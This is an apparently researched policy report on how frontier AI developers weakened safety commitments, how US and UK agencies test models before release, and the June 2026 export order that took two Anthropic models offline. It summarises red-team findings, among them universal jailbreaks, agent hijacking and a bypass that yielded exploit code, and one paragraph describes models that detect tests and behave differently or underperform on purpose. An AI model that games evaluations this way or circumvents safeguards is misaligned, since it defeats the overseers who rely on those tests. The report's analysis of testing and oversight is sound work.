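The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The last section described the same problem, in which a developer is afraid to wait alone.

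Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an escape clause in the old policy allowed weaker safeguards if rivals lacked comparable ones. They think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They also concede that the promise to pause had some force, since a company that broke it would have faced heavy public scrutiny and perhaps regulation.

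Other developers have loosened their frameworks too. The table gives examples from Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) and from Stelling and colleagues, with Anthropic's change for comparison.

| Revision | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No promise to pause; some stronger measures become recommendations for the whole industry |
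| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 | To "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI research that gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | A threshold that refers only to "historical rates" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | To have outside experts test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |

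Some companies have also made their promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors already offer. Such clauses protect a careful company from falling behind its competitors, but they also mean that one developer's lower standards can justify lower standards at all the others.

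Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 framework revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these additions are counted as material changes, the share that was weakened, removed or moved falls to just under half.

Companies published some explanation for eight of the revisions, but a reader could not clearly identify 64% of the material changes in those eight from what the company wrote. This was true of 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. These percentages are approximate because language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, although it had promised in Seoul to give public reasons for changes. Judged by the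 wording of the commitments, this is a clearer breach than Google's late report.

### Separating the promise from the company's own plans

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of a promise by comparing companies before and after signing, and by comparing them with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and scored them once. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first seven's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done to meet each promise, partly to clarify what the companies would have done anyway.

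Promises that are costly to keep are the most informative, since a company has little reason to keep them other than having made them. The best evidence would be a dated record showing a planned launch, a test result that crossed a threshold set in advance, and a launch later than planned. It would be stronger if a rival had released a similar model in the meantime, because the company would have given up sales to keep its word. None of the cases above has such a record.

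The dates of safety reports offer an easier way to test whether companies kept their promises mainly to avoid a law. If they did, their reports should have become later or thinner after January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and made new federal rules less likely. The delays over Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all came in the next few months, which is consistent with that explanation. But competition was also increasing and could have caused the delays, and they would need to be compared with any delays for earlier models.

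### What the promises made possible

Defenders can point to habits and documents that the commitments helped to create. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, for their 2024 testing agreements with CAISI. The Frontier Model Forum published technical reports partly to help its members meet their commitments. The British lawmakers could criticise Google in specific terms because it had signed a public text.

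The frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules, according to Williams and Freund. In its 2025 law, California's legislature recognised that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of legal rules and cases). But it found that some developers' reports were too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public, and it made reporting compulsory.

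## What does testing before release give a government?

Officials who test a model before its release can see for themselves what it can do and point out flaws in its safeguards in time to fix them. Developers have strengthened their safeguards several times after such tests. But there is no clear public case of a test result delaying a launch, and the testing agreements don't appear to give any government the power to stop one.

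### How the agreements work

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signs a separate agreement with each company. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the centre access to major new models before and after their public release. In return, the centre planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding.

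In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs". NIST did not list the changed terms. It had presented the work in 2024 as safety research with a British partner, but in 2026 it emphasised national security and international competition in AI and did not mention Britain.

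The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five companies as all of the major US frontier labs, though they did not include Meta.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need this version because they can't tell from a refusal whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or just declines to use it. They can then attack the protected version to see how hard it would be for a criminal to use the same ability.

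Evaluators from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that they couldn't show to a company. But the developer may never learn exactly what the testers did or found.

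NIST expects the government to use the test results to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and understand what AI can do. Neither of its announcements mentions a veto over releases, and a non-binding agreement could hardly create an enforceable one. In July 2026 a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. CNBC's article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cited two unnamed people who said the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. If they were right, the administration was relying on something other than the testing agreements.

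By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. That total seems to include assessments made after release, so it is not a count of models that CAISI checked before launch. Some evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not explain why they were unreleased, but the developers may not have finished them or may have wanted them only for internal use.

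The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also relies on developers to volunteer their models. It says it tests safeguards to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure.

### What the testers found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describe these tests in detail. The companies published them on the same day in September 2025.

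| What the agencies tested | Testers | Access | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access, then tests of the released product; length not given | Two vulnerabilities | Within one business day of CAISI's report, apparently after release |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | May to August 2025, before and during the two launches | More than a dozen reports, including universal jailbreaks | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to classifiers; number made before launch not given |
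| Anthropic's classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and UK AISI | Several versions, before and after release; length not given | Several kinds, including universal jailbreaks; number not given | Patches, better detection and one redesign |

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. The two vulnerabilities it found could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. Developing the attack took expertise in both conventional hacking and AI, which may be why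 OpenAI hadn't found the problem itself. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

UK AISI searched for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers its internal policies, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

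UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who did the same.

This much access makes the number of flaws harder to interpret. A real attacker can't read the monitor's reasoning and has to worry about being banned, so some of these flaws would have been much harder to find from outside. But attackers can keep trying for as long as a product is on sale, while UK AISI had about three months before GPT-5 came out.

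Anthropic gave both agencies early versions of its classifiers, along with models whose protection ranged from none to full. The testers could also see how the classifiers scored each attempt. They found several ways to disguise harmful requests, and Anthropic patched some of these one by one. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem, so the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The agencies also built software that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still working on its response to that result when it published its account.

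Both companies had reason to make the collaboration look successful, and they chose which examples to publish. But NIST backed their main claim and credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements. It's harder to know how many of the flaws the companies would have found without help. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, so it would probably have found some of them anyway.

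### Safeguards changed, but apparently not launch dates

Neither company reported that these tests delayed a launch or limited who could use a model. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while UK AISI was still testing, and described the testing as ongoing and not tied to one launch. Anthropic did not mention holding back a model while it restructured its safeguards. The tests could still have caused a short, undisclosed delay, since neither company compared its planned launch dates with the actual ones.

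The companies had little reason to resist the fixes. A developer would much rather hear about a flaw from CAISI than from an attacker, and many flaws are quick to fix. Developers have more reason to resist a delay, because they lose revenue and the government doesn't.

In 2026 the US government influenced when models came out and who could use them, but there is no public evidence that a test under these agreements was the reason. Two White House offices requested the limited preview of GPT-5.6. CAISI tested Fable 5's new safeguards during the June dispute, but an export-control order had already led Anthropic to withdraw the model.

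Test results can still affect a release indirectly, by making an order more or less likely. In the earlier worked example, a 25% chance of an order made the developer willing to accept a delay of up to 12 days. If a reassuring result lowers that chance to 10%, the developer will accept at most 0.10 × 48 = 4.8 days. A worrying result would raise the limit. The NSA's separate benchmarking of models' cyber abilities could also change the chance of an order.

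A developer that expects good results has a reason to invite testers early. Officials who know this may treat a developer's reluctance as a warning sign, which pressures developers that expect worse results to take part too. This may be one reason five companies signed agreements that no law required.

### The United States asks to test first

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also defended the request "because they're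 American companies", and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can find them in American networks, and every organisation with early access is another place the model or its findings could leak from. But the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June, so either US agencies had tested it even earlier or the rule did not yet apply.

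Anthropic appears to have complied. Earlier in September it had offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of US organisations, and not to UK AISI. It promised to work with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

The request reportedly also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies had launched these models on 22 September, two days before the Politico story. Neither explained its response in public. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

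The request changed who tested the models, but apparently not when the public got them. The companies could easily comply, since they could launch without the British tests. Refusing might have angered a government that had forced Anthropic to suspend two models three months earlier. UK AISI had more to lose, because once a model is public, it can use the model like any other customer but still needs the developer to provide a version without safeguards, and it can no longer suggest fixes before launch.

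On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the restriction, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the change applied to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

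At the start of December, UK AISI therefore had permission, but no right, to test American models before release. It still needs each developer's consent, and the White House could make the same request again.

### What the tests can miss

Developers decide how much time testers get. UK AISI spent three months on OpenAI's biological safeguards, but this was part of a collaboration that OpenAI considered one of the deepest of its kind, so it isn't typical. Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but apparently found both vulnerabilities after the launch. Testers who have only a few days can run standard tests but have little chance of discovering an attack that combines several flaws, so a clean result from them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

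Developers also decide how much help testers get. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI. Anthropic shared documents about weaknesses it already knew of and kept daily contact with the testers at critical times. A less willing company could meet the same kind of agreement by providing a model with its safeguards on and no documents. Testers who need a company's help with its next model may also hesitate to embarrass it over the current one.

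Some models can recognise when they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave well during it and differently with customers, or it could hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. This is a problem when testers look for deception or a dangerous ability and find none. Before relying on that result, they need other evidence, such as more realistic tests or a check of the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. The problem matters much less in a search for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works is a real flaw whatever the model suspected.

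### Who do CAISI's testers answer to?

By late 2026, critics also doubted whether CAISI could report its findings freely. The centre had lost two directors that year. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly had to leave after four days. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then ran CAISI as acting director.

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official defended the plan, citing coordination problems with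 the Commerce Department and saying that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

A month later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former government officials. But The Information's sources included a serving White House official and a senior Commerce Department official, so the general move towards White House control seems well supported, even if the exact arrangement is unclear.

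Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise CAISI's decisions, and that someone might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Officials who want to delay a release could also push CAISI for an alarming result. The offices led by Kratsios and Cairncross both asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross's office also made the request about British testers. Pressure in either direction would give developers less reason to trust the tests or to share their most sensitive information.

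The arrangement also has advantages. If the testers work near the people who negotiate with developers, those people may get test results sooner and understand them better. Some observers think being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had already asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. Instead, it pointed to Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from a council of science and technology advisers. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed its findings.

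## How did the United States take two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Lutnick lifted the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a filter and promised closer cooperation. The order affected the public far more than any known pre-deployment test has. Several lawyers doubt that it was legal, and the public evidence of danger is weak.

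### The model that Anthropic held back

Two months earlier, Anthropic had itself chosen not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the announcement on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

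Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

The choice of partners soon caused trouble with the government. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The company named in news reports denied any such link.

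Anthropic cut off the company's access, but the two sides disagree about why. The White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that report is correct, part of the government wanted an order before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

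### Three days on the market

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had built. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered strong enough. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology instead of Fable 5. Early data showed that at least 95% of sessions never needed this substitute, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

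Anthropic had prepared for jailbreaks. It began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate any jailbreaks, a policy some customers disliked. The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another source close to Anthropic said only that officials had known of the plan and had not objected.

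Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House.

Accounts differ on how that conversation came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the company was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a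 strong financial reason not to exaggerate. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

### The refusal and the order

Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the model on Friday morning. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". At about 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.

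Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials that day. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but didn't agree to withdraw anything. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers lost access by about 10 p.m.

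David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic was willing to work on the jailbreak but not to stop selling the model in the meantime.

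The bargaining model described earlier assumes a limited delay, but officials don't appear to have offered Anthropic one. Without a date for the models' return, agreeing to withdraw them could have hurt the company nearly as much as an order. Amodei also reportedly assumed that officials had misunderstood the jailbreak, so he may have thought an order unlikely. But by refusing, Anthropic gave up the valuable option of withdrawing the models voluntarily and choosing when to bring them back.

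### What the letter required

The letter was an is-informed letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs an export licence for stated activities. The department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). They are quick to issue, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the Anthropic letter and that none needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

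Lutnick required a licence to export either model to "any destination worldwide" or give it to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
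- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground is a poor match for a worldwide order. A British hospital or a Canadian programmer is not a Chinese military-intelligence user, yet both needed a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person.

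There are also doubts about the first ground. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked which official would decide whether the models could return, one of twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

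### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually apply when a company sends something abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, an American firm that shows a controlled chip design to a visiting engineer from India may need a licence, just as it might to send the design to India.

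Customers use Fable 5 remotely and never receive its trained parameters or source code. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software this way was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

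Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government could reply. The government's best argument may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. A distiller can gain some of the original model's abilities without having a copy of it, and Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the regulations don't treat a finished computer program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like its source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make a program a controlled release, it's hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

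The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not name any such items.

The government's position was weakest for ordinary customers and stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees, since some of them may work directly with the trained parameters. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

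### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order covered foreign nationals in the United States. Blocking individual accounts wouldn't have been enough either, since a business customer might have foreign employees. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, and the order took effect at once, so Anthropic cut off everybody.

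The shutdown also affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Officials can be reluctant to carry out a threat that also hurts the government, but they went ahead with this one.

### The lawsuit

On 23 June Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a related law on emergency powers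 protects from controls.

Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. By early December, no ruling or dismissal in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* had become public. A judge could decide there is nothing left to rule on, although Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

The threat of such an order still works as long as no court has ruled on it. The government took the models down in one evening, while a lawsuit can easily take months, so a company may have to obey an order that it would eventually defeat in court. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

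### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. They cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such safeguards. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

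The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick listed the approved institutions in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In April Anthropic had chosen its partners in consultation with officials, but now the Commerce Department decided which institutions got access.

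On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this as a return to the situation before the order. That is true for Fable 5 but only partly for Mythos 5. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore kept some influence over access after the licence requirement ended.

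In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

### The terms of the settlement

According to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters had seen, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. These promises are vague, but Anthropic also published a more detailed list. It described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, but didn't always say which was which. The table separates the two as far as Anthropic's wording and its earlier dealings with the government allow.

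| Subject | Already in place before the order | Apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Classifiers that block many harmless requests as a precaution | A classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests |
| Early access | Testing by CAISI before and after release, including tests of classifiers | Wider early access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help evaluators |
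| Information | Cooperation with CAISI on weaknesses in safeguards | Prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication |
| Research | Joint work on testing and evaluation | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power, with no figure given |
| Jailbreak reports | No common scale for severity | A draft scale, a reporting programme for outside researchers and round-the-clock monitoring of the main reporting channels |

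Anthropic also promised to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Trump had ordered the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409, ten days before the dispute, so Anthropic might well have joined anyway.

Only the new classifier changed what customers could do with Fable 5. According to Anthropic, it added little protection because the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have done more to help both sides end the dispute than to fix a weakness.

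The government's more lasting gains were earlier access, Anthropic's help with testing, and the ability to threaten the company again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

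Anthropic got its products back on the market, which mattered a great deal because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would be wary of a business whose best models the government could switch off. Anthropic also offered to help write an industry-wide standard, which might protect it from being singled out again.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks has four criteria. Two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

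| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts can work significantly faster |
| Breadth | The technique works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

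The Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain, judging by Anthropic's own test results. The company also called it narrow, which implies a low score for breadth. It did not publish scores for the other two criteria, which could have been higher. A jailbreak can be very easy to use and still do little harm if it unlocks only what people could get elsewhere.

The June proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores or at what level a government should act. It specified a response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic would start deploying preliminary protections against these as soon as it had confirmed their severity. An official and a developer could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model, but they would know what they disagreed about, which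 wasn't clear on 12 June.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The best argument for the order rests on Anthropic's own statements about its model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the company had judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public. If people could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the public had something close to that version. Anthropic had also written, ten days before the order, that nobody had yet built good enough safeguards. An official who read that and then heard from Amazon had good reason to be alarmed.

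This argument depends on whether the jailbreak unlocked the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous, and the public evidence suggests it didn't. Anthropic gave the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic ran the tests and chose to show Moussouris the report, so neither the tests nor her assessment is fully independent. But Anthropic named the models it tested, so Amazon and the government could easily have checked the result.

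The tests show that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but they do not rule out that the technique could have unlocked something worse. On 12 June officials had known of the jailbreak for about a day and could not rule that out either, so asking for a short pause was reasonable. The case for keeping the model offline weakened as the testing went on, and nobody has published evidence that the technique did unlock more. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but the government has not released that evaluation.

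A jailbreak also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its users were trusted partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little. The suspicion about China explains this part better. A person familiar with the matter said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The first list of approved users consisted of US institutions, which fits this explanation. But if access from abroad was the worry, Lutnick could have restricted particular foreign partners without cutting off American ones.

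Anthropic objected that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is right if any jailbreak justifies a recall, since every model has some. An administration official described a narrower standard to Axios, under which only models at least as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration. The official said other developers' models did not worry the government because they were less capable than that. By that standard, most releases in June could have gone ahead. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so the narrower standard would soon cover much of the industry.

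### Was the order a way to punish a critic?

Anthropic had many opponents in the administration. Sacks had accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. In August a judge called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless (WNYC, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A separate case over the designation was still before an appeals court in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

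Officials' comments also suggest that personal feelings mattered. One official told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might come down to a change of attitude, so that everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". Lutnick addressed his later letters to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, rather than to Amodei. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around Amodei.

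Still, revenge doesn't explain the case well. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors. The administration had been repairing relations with the company before the telecommunications dispute and had approved most of the new Glasswing partners. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order. None of the published settlement terms required Anthropic to make concessions on military use. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although Altman was on much better terms with Trump.

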